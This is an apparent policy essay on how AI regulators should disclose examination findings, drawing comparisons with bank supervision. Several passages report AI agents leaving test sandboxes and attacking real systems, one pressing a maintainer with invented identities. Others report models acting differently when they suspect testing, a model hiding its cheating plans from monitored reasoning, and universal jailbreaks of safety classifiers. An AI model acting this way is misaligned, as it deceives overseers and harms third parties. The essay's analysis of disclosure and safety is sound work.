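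Errors in the answer key can make a model look less capable than it is, because it loses marks for correct answers. Miller (2026) reported in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* that a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had errors. A mathematics score is unlikely to decide whether a model is safe to release. Similar errors in a test of biological or hacking knowledge would be worse, because a dangerous model could appear harmless.

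Models may also behave better when they recognize a test than they would in ordinary use. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model sometimes said it thought it was being tested. In some cases, the model behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion. Nobody has fully solved this problem, but developers can look for such remarks in their transcripts and give less weight to the results of those tests.

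Regulators should publish everything about flawed tests except the questions, the answers and any cues that reveal to a model that it is being tested. Many developers use the same public benchmarks, so a finding about a flaw in one benchmark need not identify any particular firm. Publishing the questions, answers or cues would leak them again, perhaps into the training data of future models.

### Mistakes in training

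Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and many try not to reward or penalize that text during training, because doing so can teach the model to hide its intentions. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to leave the plans out of its reasoning while it continued to cheat.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had partly broken this rule by accident. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 percent of its reinforcement learning episodes, the practice attempts from which a model learns. Any company that trains models this way could make the same error, and can check for it by recording the text each reward program receives. Retraining an affected model would cost far more than the check, but a developer that knows about the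 error can at least rely less on that model's written reasoning.

An attacker has no obvious use for this information, and the finding can leave out the model and the percentage. Regulators should publish such mistakes in full. Publication may do the most good for this class of mistake, because the error is obscure and often missed but easy to look for.

Harmful training data needs more caution. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described early versions of the model that sometimes imitated a deceptive AI character from the company's own published experiments, whose transcripts had entered the training data. Other developers that collect text from the internet could have picked up the same transcripts. A finding that identified the transcripts would let those developers remove them, and it would not reveal which firm had been examined, because anyone could have downloaded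 them.

A saboteur could also write data designed to pass a developer's screening. A detailed account of which examples got through, and why, would show saboteurs how to write more. Regulators should therefore describe these failures only in general terms. They can say that screening missed harmful data, describe the behavior that revealed it, and advise developers to test the trained model as well as the data. They should name a dataset only if it is already public, and send examples of deliberate poisoning only to developers.

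### Test environments that agents leave

The Record reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all confirmed that the same outside evaluator, Irregular, was involved in incidents in 2026 in which their models reached real systems. Irregular runs security tests on AI models. Anthropic attributed its three incidents to a misunderstanding that left the test machines connected to the internet while its models were told they had no access. In one, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it.

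Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains part of what went wrong. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for the models to attack, and its name happened to match a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for this, but the domain was obscure and the check missed it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models went after the real domain, even though their instructions gave them internal addresses for the target.

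Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a more alarming case with a different cause. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, much like Trajectory's impossible task. But AISI found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

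Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had grouped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, which led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. The regulator should describe each cause separately, because a single finding that "agents left their test environments" would hide these differences, and a developer that had fixed an accidental connection might think it had dealt with the whole problem.

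The fixes are easy to share. AISI reported on October 1, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and started confirming that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It described these changes to help others who do similar work. Looking up every invented name before a test could prevent a mistake like Irregular's. None of this helps an attacker much, and so many organizations have had such incidents that a carefully written finding could refer to any of them. Regulators should publish findings of this kind in full.

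### Monitoring, safeguards and model weights

Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Regulators should publish findings of incomplete monitoring in general terms and share the details only with people who can close the gaps.

Weaknesses in safeguards against misuse are riskier to discuss before they are fixed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. The testers found several kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The developers then used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

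The technical details of an unpatched weakness, like those of a working jailbreak, would help attackers as well as the other developers who need them, so regulators should send them only to developers. Once the affected firms have fixed the weakness, a general account of it may be safe to publish, though a regulator should first check that the same method no longer works on competitors' models.

Protecting model weights is closer to ordinary bank cybersecurity. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its safeguards. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by certain sophisticated insiders, including some employees with access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic announced this limit, but an examiner might well find a similar gap at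 a company that had not announced it.

Anthropic also described limiting how fast data can leave its network, a defense that others can copy. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives security staff more time to notice a theft. A regulator could recommend this without explaining how a thief might reach any particular company's weights. It should publish in general terms, as British regulators do in the CBEST reports. Capable thieves already know that the weights are valuable, so a general warning is unlikely to encourage them, and it could help a smaller developer that may not know which defenses the larger ones use. If the regulator finds an open route to a particular firm's weights, it should tell only that firm until the route is closed, because competitors have no need to know.

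### Departures from a developer's own safety framework

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, but denied breaking the framework. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work independently for long periods.

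An anonymous finding would have been almost useless here. Other developers have different frameworks, so they could not have departed from this one. Quoting the disputed clause would identify OpenAI, and without the clause a reader couldn't judge whether the company had broken its commitment. The company already knows what it promised, so publicity is more likely than instruction to change its conduct, as with OSHA's press releases.

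The regulator should name a firm that has been confirmed to have departed significantly from its published framework. It should first give the firm a chance to respond, because these cases can depend on how a sentence in the framework is interpreted. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties from large developers that do not follow their published frameworks, and a lawsuit would make the name public anyway. Small lapses that a firm corrects promptly can stay in the examination report. If several frameworks share an ambiguity, the regulator could describe it in a separate publication without naming any firm.

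The argument against naming developers is that a company that expects public criticism for missing a demanding commitment might replace it with a vague one. That is a real drawback, but outsiders can see the change in the published framework, whereas they may never learn about a broken promise that the regulator keeps confidential.

### Faults that only one firm has, or that nobody can fix

Suppose a developer builds a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text, and examiners find that the developer's monitoring misses problems as a result. Competitors whose models reason in words do not have this fault, and everyone in the industry would know whose model an anonymized finding described. The regulator should require the firm to correct the fault but should not publish the finding yet. It should reconsider publishing if a second developer adopts the design, because the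 warning would then be useful and somewhat harder to trace. If the fault puts the public in danger and the firm will not correct it, the regulator should name the firm.

Examiners should be slow to conclude that a fault is unique to one developer. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the other two came from an OpenAI model, and several of the causes lay in how AISI had set up the exercise. The counts are also weak evidence of how common the behavior is, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

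A fault with no known repair can still be worth publishing if developers can detect it or avoid the conditions that produce it. After its incident, AISI could not say how likely the behavior was in other settings, or when the agents had understood that their targets were real. It still paused its riskiest tests until it had better controls. Other evaluators could have done the same based on its report, before anyone explained the agents' behavior.

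If nobody can fix or detect a fault and attackers could use it, the regulator should disclose it only to developers and set a date to reconsider. If the regulator simply waited for a fix, the fault could stay secret indefinitely, and the firms would be under less pressure to fix it. The regulator might eventually decide that customers need a general warning even though the fault is still not fixed.

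### When a periodic summary would be too late

Months passed before the CFPB published its finding on missing car options, and the delay may have cost some borrowers money. A similar delay would be indefensible for an AI fault that could let agents break into real companies next week.

A regulator should send an urgent alert if another organization could suffer serious harm before the next summary and could do something now to prevent it. Irregular's tests would have met both conditions. If an examiner at one developer had discovered the open internet connection, Irregular's other clients could have stopped their tests that day. The alert would have had to name Irregular so that clients knew which tests to stop, but it could have omitted the name of the examined developer.

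Companies may not send the warning themselves. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had stayed quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of the wiki, although the events closely resembled those behind the breach it disclosed in July. Other developers could have used an early description to search their own records for agents communicating through public websites. That description did not need to name OpenAI, although the wiki's owners had a good claim to know whose agents were involved.

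AISI handled its own incident faster, stopping the runs and isolating the machines within about an hour of the security alert. Before publishing its account in August, it told GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with GitHub to notify the users involved. A regulator could similarly notify the people in immediate danger first, then other developers, and publish once the details are safe to release.

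Some warnings need to go to people other than the developers. Matias and Zhang describe how, in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model cannot repair every copy people already have, so the warning has to reach the people who defend computer networks, and there are far too many of them for a confidential mailing list.

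Urgent alerts rely on early information that may be wrong, and recipients who get too many false alarms will start to ignore the alerts. An alert is also harder to anonymize than an annual summary, because readers can connect it with something that happened that week. The regulator should keep alerts short and limit them to the danger and the immediate precaution. It can publish the ordinary finding once it knows the cause, much as NASA issues urgent aviation warnings separately from its newsletter.

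### Verdicts by class

The verdicts below are starting points, so a regulator should still ask the four questions about each finding. An urgent danger overrides the normal timetable in every class.

| Class of failure | Case from 2025 or 2026 | Verdict | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed capability tests | Agents trading answers on a wiki | Publish in full | Questions, answers and cues that reveal a test |
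| Reward signals that touch protected reasoning | Claude Mythos Preview's training | Publish in full | The model and exact figures |
| Harmful training data that passes screening | Experiment transcripts in Claude Opus 4's data | Publish in general terms | Examples of deliberate poisoning |
| Test environments that agents leave | Incidents at Irregular, AISI and Trajectory Labs | Publish in full | Weaknesses still open at the organizations the agents targeted |
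| Incomplete monitoring of internal agents | METR's testing at Anthropic | Publish in general terms | All particulars of the gaps |
| Unpatched weaknesses in safeguards | Government tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers | Send only to developers | Everything until the affected firms have fixed it |
| Weak protection of model weights | Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders | Publish in general terms | Any route to a particular firm's weights |
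| Departures from a developer's own framework | The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex | Name the firm if confirmed and significant | Trade secrets and security details |

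## Hiding identities when there are only a few developers

A bank supervisor can hide one bank among thousands. The FDIC's annual summary covers about 2,755 banks, so a fact that is true of half of them still leaves more than 1,300 candidates. Identifying a single bank would take about eleven such facts. With six AI developers, two or three would be enough.

### How many developers the laws cover

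California's SB 53 defines the developers it covers by thresholds, not by name. Developers seldom reveal how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders can only estimate who has passed the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI almost certainly have, and xAI, Amazon and Microsoft may have. A reasonable guess is that five to ten companies meet both this threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold for "large" developers.

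Legislators made that group smaller. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and they raised it in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The higher threshold spared mid-sized companies the heaviest duties, but it also made a large developer easier to identify in anonymized findings. The group could grow again. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that more models may pass the computing threshold over time, and that a state department must review the definitions every year.

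More than 30 providers of general-purpose models received information requests from the EU's AI Office in August 2026, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese report. The strictest duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed those models to "a handful of companies" but noted that this could change.

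Huxiu also reports that the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients. That helps a little with anonymity, because readers who do not know which companies were examined cannot be sure which ones a finding could be about. British regulators get the same benefit by not naming the firms they test under CBEST. Such a list is harder to keep secret in AI, because journalists closely follow dealings between regulators and the leading companies.

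### From six candidates to one

The anonymity set is the group of firms to which a published finding could plausibly refer. Suppose examiners write that "a developer" connected its hacking tests to the internet by mistake, and readers know that the examiners visited six developers and found the fault at one. A reader with no other information would give each developer a one-in-six chance of being responsible.

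If the regulator also reports that an outside contractor was running the tests, and only three of the six developers use contractors for this, the chance that each of those three is the one with the fault rises to one in three. If two of them then publicly deny having the fault, and readers believe them, readers can identify the third even though it has said nothing and the regulator has not named it.

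In practice, readers would suspect some companies more than others. After the Hugging Face breach, many people would suspect OpenAI first in any finding about agents that escaped a test. If they thought OpenAI three times as likely as each of the other five companies, they would put its chance at three in eight before considering any details of the finding. Engineers also move between these companies, so a former employee may be able to identify the company from a description that a newspaper reader could match to any of the six.

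CalMatters wrote that because California will anonymize its annual report, the public won't know which AI models pose the threats it describes. That will probably be true if the state publishes only totals. If the report describes an incident in any detail, some readers may well work out which company was involved. The CFPB's rule against identifying a firm "indirectly" has no threshold for how good a reader's guess must be to count as identification, and an AI regulator with a similar rule would have to set one.

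### Why innocent firms speak up

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why silence can reveal bad news. Their argument concerns sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it but cannot fake the proof.

If five sellers have goods rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and none offers proof, buyers assume the average, which is 3, so the sellers rated 4 and 5 prove theirs are better. Buyers then assume the silent sellers average 2, so the seller rated 3 offers proof too. The seller rated 2 then does the same. Only the seller rated 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer its rating from its silence.

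The same thing could happen after an anonymized finding. A developer without the fault can reassure its customers by showing that it is not the one described. When the first of six does so, the chance that each of the others has the fault rises from one in six to one in five, which gives them more reason to do the same. After five convincing denials, customers can identify the sixth company even if it says nothing.

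The argument weakens if nobody can check the denials, because the company at fault can deny it too. If all six companies deny the fault, the chance that any one of them is responsible is again one in six. If only some deny it, the denials still reveal some information. Suppose, in the example with three candidates, that an innocent company would deny the fault 80 percent of the time and the company at fault 40 percent of the time. If two deny it and one stays silent, the chance that the silent one is responsible is 75 percent.

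A company at fault has some reason not to lie, since investors and customers may hold it accountable, and SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Outside assessors could also make denials much more convincing. If METR confirmed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a particular fault, readers could rule out both companies. Hiding the other developers' identities therefore becomes harder as some developers give better access to assessors who can publish.

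Banks cannot easily clear themselves in this way, because a bank needs its regulator's permission to publish its examination report. An AI regulator could go further and forbid developers from saying whether a finding concerns them. But it could hardly stop a company from describing its own practices in a blog post, and the rule would be hardest on innocent companies that wanted to clear their names.

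### When the group changes

Readers can also identify a company by comparing two reports. Suppose that in the first report, two of six developers failed to monitor their tests as they ran. A seventh developer then joins the group, and the figure in the next report is three of seven. If nothing has changed at the original six, the new developer has the fault. Similarly, if a company stops training frontier models and the count falls from two of six to one of five, readers will suspect the company that left.

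Companies repair faults and develop new ones, which makes the subtraction less certain. If a regulator published separate figures for the original six so that readers could follow their progress, it would remove that uncertainty and reveal the newcomer's result. METR faces this problem if it repeats its four-company pilot with Amazon included. In California, a change in the definitions could change which companies are in the group even if no company had done anything.

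The simplest protection is to avoid exact counts. "Fewer than half" describes both two of six developers and three of seven. But then readers can't see whether a fault is spreading or disappearing, which is also the main weakness of the CBEST reports.

### What each disguise costs

Even when anonymity works, it puts suspicion on companies that did nothing wrong. If one of six developers has a fault and readers cannot tell which, the five innocent companies bear five-sixths of the suspicion. They may lose a contract over it and never learn why. Naming the company at fault would clear the other five, so innocent companies in a small industry may gain more from naming than from anonymity.

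A regulator can use several methods to make a firm harder to identify, and each removes something that other developers could have used.

| Method | How it hides the firm | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Plural wording | One firm looks like several | Whether the fault is common |
| Pooling several years | Nobody can date the failure | Early warning, and any sign of a trend |
| Delay | Staff, models and news stories move on | Time to fix the same fault |
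| Coarser description | Fewer clues | The cause, and a way to check for it |
| Adding smaller developers | More candidates | Whether the fault occurs at the largest companies |
| Pooling across countries | More candidates, if the firms differ | Which country's rules and examiners the finding came from |
| Composite cases | No firm matches the whole story | Assurance that these events led to one another |

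Plural wording, the CFPB's convention, protects a firm less than it seems to. It does help if one company admits to the fault, because others may have it too. But if the phrase is "one or more developers" and five of six convincingly deny having the fault, the sixth is still exposed. Plural wording can also increase suspicion of every developer. Suppose each of six developers independently has a 20 percent chance of having a fault. The chance for each is about 17 percent if readers learn that exactly one has it, but about 27 percent if they learn only that at least one does.

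Pooling findings from several years and delaying publication both make a company harder to identify because the details become outdated. This works reasonably well in banking, where a loan servicer may use the same procedures for a decade, so old findings can still be useful. AI developers replace their models and much of their testing software within months, so by the time nobody can guess the company, the lesson may be out of date. A delay of a few months, until the company has released another model or two, is easier to defend than a delay of a year.

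Adding smaller developers to the group helps hide the developer at fault only if the smaller ones could plausibly have the same fault. The AI Office could write that the fault occurred at "one of more than 30 providers", but if it arose in a training run that only five companies could afford, informed readers would still suspect only those five. The regulator would also need to have examined the smaller companies, or the larger number would be misleading.

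Pooling findings across countries would do only a little to hide which developer a finding is about. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts organizations like AISI in ten other countries, but Britain, the EU, California and New York are all concerned with largely the same American companies. Combining their findings would produce more evidence but add few developers to the pool. Including Chinese developers would help more. AISI and its American counterpart have already jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, though testing a model that anyone can obtain is much easier than examining the company that made it.

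A composite case combines details from two or more firms into one account. Every firm involved can truthfully deny that the account describes it, so denials don't help readers work out which firms were involved. But readers may spend time guarding against a chain of events that never happened. Composites are better suited to training exercises than to findings, and a regulator that uses one should say so.

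### One finding at three levels of detail

Coarser description is the method a regulator will use most, and the loss depends heavily on which details it cuts. Suppose examiners found a grading error in a test of dangerous knowledge. A full account might read:

> A developer tested its newest model's knowledge of dangerous biology before release. The grading software cut off long answers and marked them wrong. The model scored below its predecessor, and the company released it with lighter safeguards. A contractor found the error eleven weeks later while regrading answers by hand.

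This is useful, and probably not anonymous. Developers often publish test results when they release a model, so a reader could look for one that did worse in biology than its predecessor. There might be only one. A more careful version leaves that clue out:

> A developer's grading software cut off long answers in a test of dangerous knowledge and marked them wrong, which made a model look less capable than it was. Developers should regrade by hand a sample of long answers their software marked wrong.

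Another developer could still make the check in an afternoon. Leaving out biology may even help, since a company that worries mainly about hacking might have skipped the first version. But readers no longer learn that a surprisingly low score was the warning sign, or that the error led to weaker safeguards, which is the detail most likely to persuade a manager to pay for better grading. Cutting further produces this:

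> Some developers had weaknesses in how they scored capability tests. Developers should make sure that their scoring is accurate.

The third version hides the company's identity very well but is nearly useless, because every developer already believes that its scoring is accurate. The regulator should publish the second version. If that would still identify the company, the regulator should ask the company for consent to name it, or send the finding only to other developers, who may guess the source but can at least fix the same fault if they have it.

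### The UK institute's unnamed models

Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried something similar with test results in May 2024. It published an evaluation of five language models already in public use, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and sent each developer detailed findings about its own model (AISI, 2024).

AISI tried to jailbreak four of the models, and all four gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 percent of cases when researchers made five attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Any developer could take that as a warning, so the names hardly mattered for this result. But Green also complied with up to 28 percent of one set of harmful questions without any jailbreak, and a business that used one of the five models could not tell whether it was using Green.

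A determined reader could probably have identified at least some of the models. AISI tested them partly on 95 public hacking challenges, 83 written for high school students and 12 for university students, and published the success rates. The reader could have run the same challenges on the best-known models of the time and compared the results.

The colors also stayed the same from test to test, so readers could combine results to help identify a model. Green did slightly worse than human experts in chemistry and biology, and completed under 10 percent of the short agent tasks, compared with 20 to 40 percent for Purple and Blue. Differences in model versions and test software would have made identification less reliable. AISI could have made identification harder still by shuffling the colors for each test, but then readers could not have seen whether a model that was weak in one area was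 weak in others.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on research on more than 30 systems and labels no models or companies. Even with that many candidates, readers may be able to identify some of the models. Many of the charts plot results against each model's public release date, with a line showing the best result so far. A jump in the line marks a record set by a model released around that date, and there may have been only one plausible candidate. Another chart uses scores on GPQA, a public science test for which developers often announce their own results, so readers may be able to match a score to a model.

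The report's comparison of safeguards may reveal more about developers' identities. AISI describes two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the first, but over seven hours and a newly invented attack to jailbreak the second. Just before this, AISI credits recent progress to stronger safeguards and gives examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers might guess that one of those two made the second system, though AISI does not say so. The second system's developer has good reason to claim the result, which would leave fewer candidates for the first.

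Anonymization works best for models that never set a record, because they are harder to identify in the charts. Identification might do little harm in a report about capabilities, since companies often advertise high scores. An examination finding is closer to an accusation, so a regulator would have to be more careful about leaving a release date on a chart.

AISI now often names the models it tests. It began doing so before the trends report, with joint American and British evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri emphasize, has evidently not stopped it from publishing unfavorable findings about a named model.

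The named results could make it easier to identify the developers behind future anonymous ones. AISI said it would publish regular editions of the trends report, though its blog listed no second edition as of late November 2026. If the next edition includes a test that AISI has also used in a named evaluation, readers could match the named score to an unlabeled point on the chart. AISI could prevent this by using different tests or grouping the scores into broad bands, but either would make trends harder to follow.

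## Candor, trade secrets and dangerous detail

Even when a finding is well disguised, the firm will worry about what else might be disclosed from its confidential file. Bank supervisors give two main reasons for keeping such files closed. Banks and examiners speak more frankly when they trust that their words will stay private, and news of a bank's weaknesses could start a run. The concern about frankness also applies to AI developers, although there is little evidence for it. The risk of a run mostly does not apply, but a developer's file may contain technical details that would be dangerous to publish even anonymously.

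### The case for secrecy

Examiners with legal powers can demand any document they know exists, but they depend on the firm's staff to tell them about the rest. An engineer who mentions that a monitoring tool keeps missing alerts may save examiners weeks of searching, or point them to a fault they would never have found. The engineer is less likely to mention it if the remark could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

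The CFPB makes this argument briefly in *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 30, Summer 2023* (2023), the issue that described the missing car options. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, makes it at more length in a proposal to change its disclosure rules. The OCC (2026) says poorly controlled disclosure would make banks wary of sharing information and discourage the agency from giving them meaningful criticism. Kleymenova and Tomy found more boilerplate in enforcement orders once regulators had to publish them, and examiners might become just as guarded if they expected outsiders to read their reports.

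A bank lends out much of the money its customers deposit, so even a sound bank can fail in a run, when many of them want their money back at once. Banking Perspectives' *Are Banking Regulators Special* traces the American tradition of secret examinations to a time when panics were frequent. Runs can now be much faster. Depositors took more than $40 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023, and its managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Keeping the examiners' criticisms secret did not prevent the run, which followed the bank's own announcement that it had sold securities at a loss and was seeking new capital.

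An AI developer has no depositors who could start a run. Its business customers can switch to a competitor and its investors can refuse to put in more money, but a sound company would usually have time to answer a damaging report. The closest thing to a run would be attackers rushing to exploit a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed. Removing the name from a finding largely removes the danger of a bank run, but it does much less to stop attackers, because they can try the same method on every developer's models.

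Candor probably matters at least as much in AI as in banking, because AI regulators are new, developers' systems change every few months, and examiners will often not know what to ask. Where access is voluntary, as it is for METR, a company that regrets its openness can also restrict or end that access.

### A privilege with gaps

Confidential examination reports are especially at risk of disclosure in lawsuits, so US courts developed the bank examination privilege, which lets regulators withhold supervisory opinions from the parties. One of the leading cases began when shareholders sued a bank holding company and subpoenaed its examination reports from the OCC and the Federal Reserve. In a 1992 opinion by Judge Ginsburg, quoted by the law firm K&L Gates, the federal appeals court in Washington called bank supervision "relatively informal and more or less continuous" and reasoned that communication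 between banks and examiners must be the same.

*Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Bulletin*, explains how limited the privilege is. The privilege covers examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations, but a court can still order disclosure if the party seeking the material shows good cause, meaning a strong enough need for it. A bank cannot waive the privilege, and it needs its regulator's support to use it because only regulators can assert it. In 1997 the OCC directed a bank's lawyers not to produce 12 years of examination reports, even for private inspection, and wrote that the privilege belonged to the agency.

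The larger weakness is that judges created the privilege and Congress never wrote it into a statute. Under the federal rules of evidence, a court-made federal privilege applies to claims under federal law, but a federal court hearing claims under state law uses the state's privilege rules. In one such case, a federal court in Kentucky found that the state did not treat examination records as privileged, which left FDIC and Federal Reserve records unprotected. The parties settled before the court ruled on the agencies' request to reconsider. By contrast, a federal statute makes banks' reports of suspicious transactions confidential, so they are protected in both kinds of case.

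People who sue AI developers over injuries will often rely on state law, such as negligence or product liability rules. A court-made privilege could therefore fail in many of the cases that developers fear most. Judges also might not extend a banking privilege to an AI regulator. A legislature that wants this protection should put it in the law that creates the examinations. It should also copy a separate banking provision that lets a bank show examiners its lawyers' confidential advice and still withhold that advice from its opponents in court.

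### What the Silicon Valley Bank files revealed

Critics of secrecy argue that it protects supervisors at least as much as banks. In *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (Brookings, 2019), Peter Conti-Brown writes that examiners often know about practices that hurt consumers when the consumers do not. Banks can also withhold bad news that other companies would have to give their investors. When he was co-writing a history of bank supervision, agency lawyers told him and his co-author that the law forbade sharing confidential records, some more than a century old.

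Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, two banking lawyers and a former Treasury official who say they seldom agree on policy, similarly argue in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows* that outsiders cannot tell whether examiners have grown too close to the banks or are pursuing political goals. They accept that trade secrets and national security justify some confidentiality. In Britain, Cooley reports, Andrew Tyrie, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, warned the head of the PRA that what was both convenient for regulators and commercially advantageous to firms could harm investors, consumers and taxpayers.

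The critics got unusually good evidence after Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision along with 25 documents, including examination reports and letters to the bank. It explained in *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* that the failure was exceptional and that the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality.

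According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, the bank's parent company had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors had rated management satisfactory from 2017 through 2021 while repeatedly noting weak risk management. In November 2021 they issued six findings about liquidity, the company's ability to meet withdrawals, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory the following August. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have required fixes, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

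The Federal Reserve wrote this account knowing the outcome, so the warning signs may look clearer than they did at the time. The account still supports the critics, because outsiders could not have known how many problems supervisors had found or how little they had done about them. An anonymized summary might have warned other banks about unreliable models of interest rate risk, but it would not have revealed that one bank had 31 open findings and that its supervisors were still gathering evidence.

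A summary might even have missed the warning about interest rates. Examiners noticed deficiencies in how the bank managed interest rate risk from 2020 onward, but raised them only in written advice or spoken remarks until they issued a formal finding in November 2022. An AI regulator that summarizes only formal findings could likewise omit an important fault for years, so its writers should also see what examiners mentioned informally.

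### Whether disclosure makes firms less frank

The OCC and the CFPB argue that publication damages candor, but neither offers data from any disclosure to support this. If they are right, banks should have become more guarded with examiners after the Federal Reserve released its supervisory files on Silicon Valley Bank. That would be a weak test, though, because the bank had already failed and healthy banks had little reason to expect the same treatment.

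Other evidence is indirect. The CFPB stated the candor argument in the introduction to a set of anonymized findings, after publishing such findings for more than a decade, so it evidently did not think they stopped firms from talking. Tahyar (2019) told a Senate committee that leaks of confidential supervisory information were increasing, so banks that trusted in secrecy already had to do so despite some breaches. Pilots send NASA many reports when it hides their names, but they also get protection from penalties, so it is hard to separate the two incentives.

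This evidence is enough to justify protecting what individual employees tell examiners, since exposing them would add little to a warning and could plausibly do harm, but it is too weak to justify withholding anonymized findings altogether. An AI regulator could collect better evidence by recording, from its first examination, which faults firms volunteered and which ones examiners had to find. If the volunteered share fell sharply after a publication, the regulator would have reason to change what it published.

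### The 2026 proposals to loosen bank secrecy

The OCC, an American bank regulator, wrote in its August 2026 proposal that its own rules generally give confidentiality too much weight. The FDIC had published a similar proposal, *Disclosure of Information* (2026), on June 30. Comments on both closed on October 5, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026). Neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December.

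Both agencies would let banks share confidential findings with certain outsiders, such as possible merger partners, without asking permission each time. The FDIC would also generally let banks disclose information that is at least 25 years old. The OCC would release its own records of that age in response to public records requests, unless a legal exemption applied and it had good cause to withhold them. The OCC reasons that after 25 years most of the people involved have left and most of the criticisms no longer apply, so releasing the records poses very little risk of discouraging frank discussion.

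The same reasoning would support a much shorter delay in AI, where findings go out of date sooner. Even for banks, Conti-Brown would prefer a delay of years to one of decades, and he points out that the Federal Reserve releases its monetary policy deliberations after five years. A five-year-old examination file would teach AI developers little, but it would let outsiders judge whether examiners had acted on what they knew. Prompt anonymized findings would teach developers more but make examiners harder to judge, so a regulator could reasonably publish both. It would still have to check each old file for methods and security arrangements the company still used.

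The OCC would also allow anyone's confidential information to appear in published statistics or in an "anonymized anecdote" that does not directly or indirectly reveal a person's or company's affairs. Only the CFPB may use its own similar permission. The OCC's wording does not appear to have that limit, so a bank might be able to warn others about a fault that examiners found in its own operations.

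### Trade secrets, stolen files, customers and lawsuits

Anonymity does not protect a trade secret, which loses its value once competitors know it, even if they don't know whose it was. But a finding seldom needs to include one. If an unusual training method exposed a model's private reasoning to the program that scores it, other developers need to know about the exposure and how to check for it, but not how the method works. The regulator could give the firm a few days to point out any passages that reveal a trade secret and explain why. The regulator should make the final decision, because a company can describe almost anything embarrassing as a secret. California will need a procedure like this because SB 53 keeps trade secrets out of the state's annual report.

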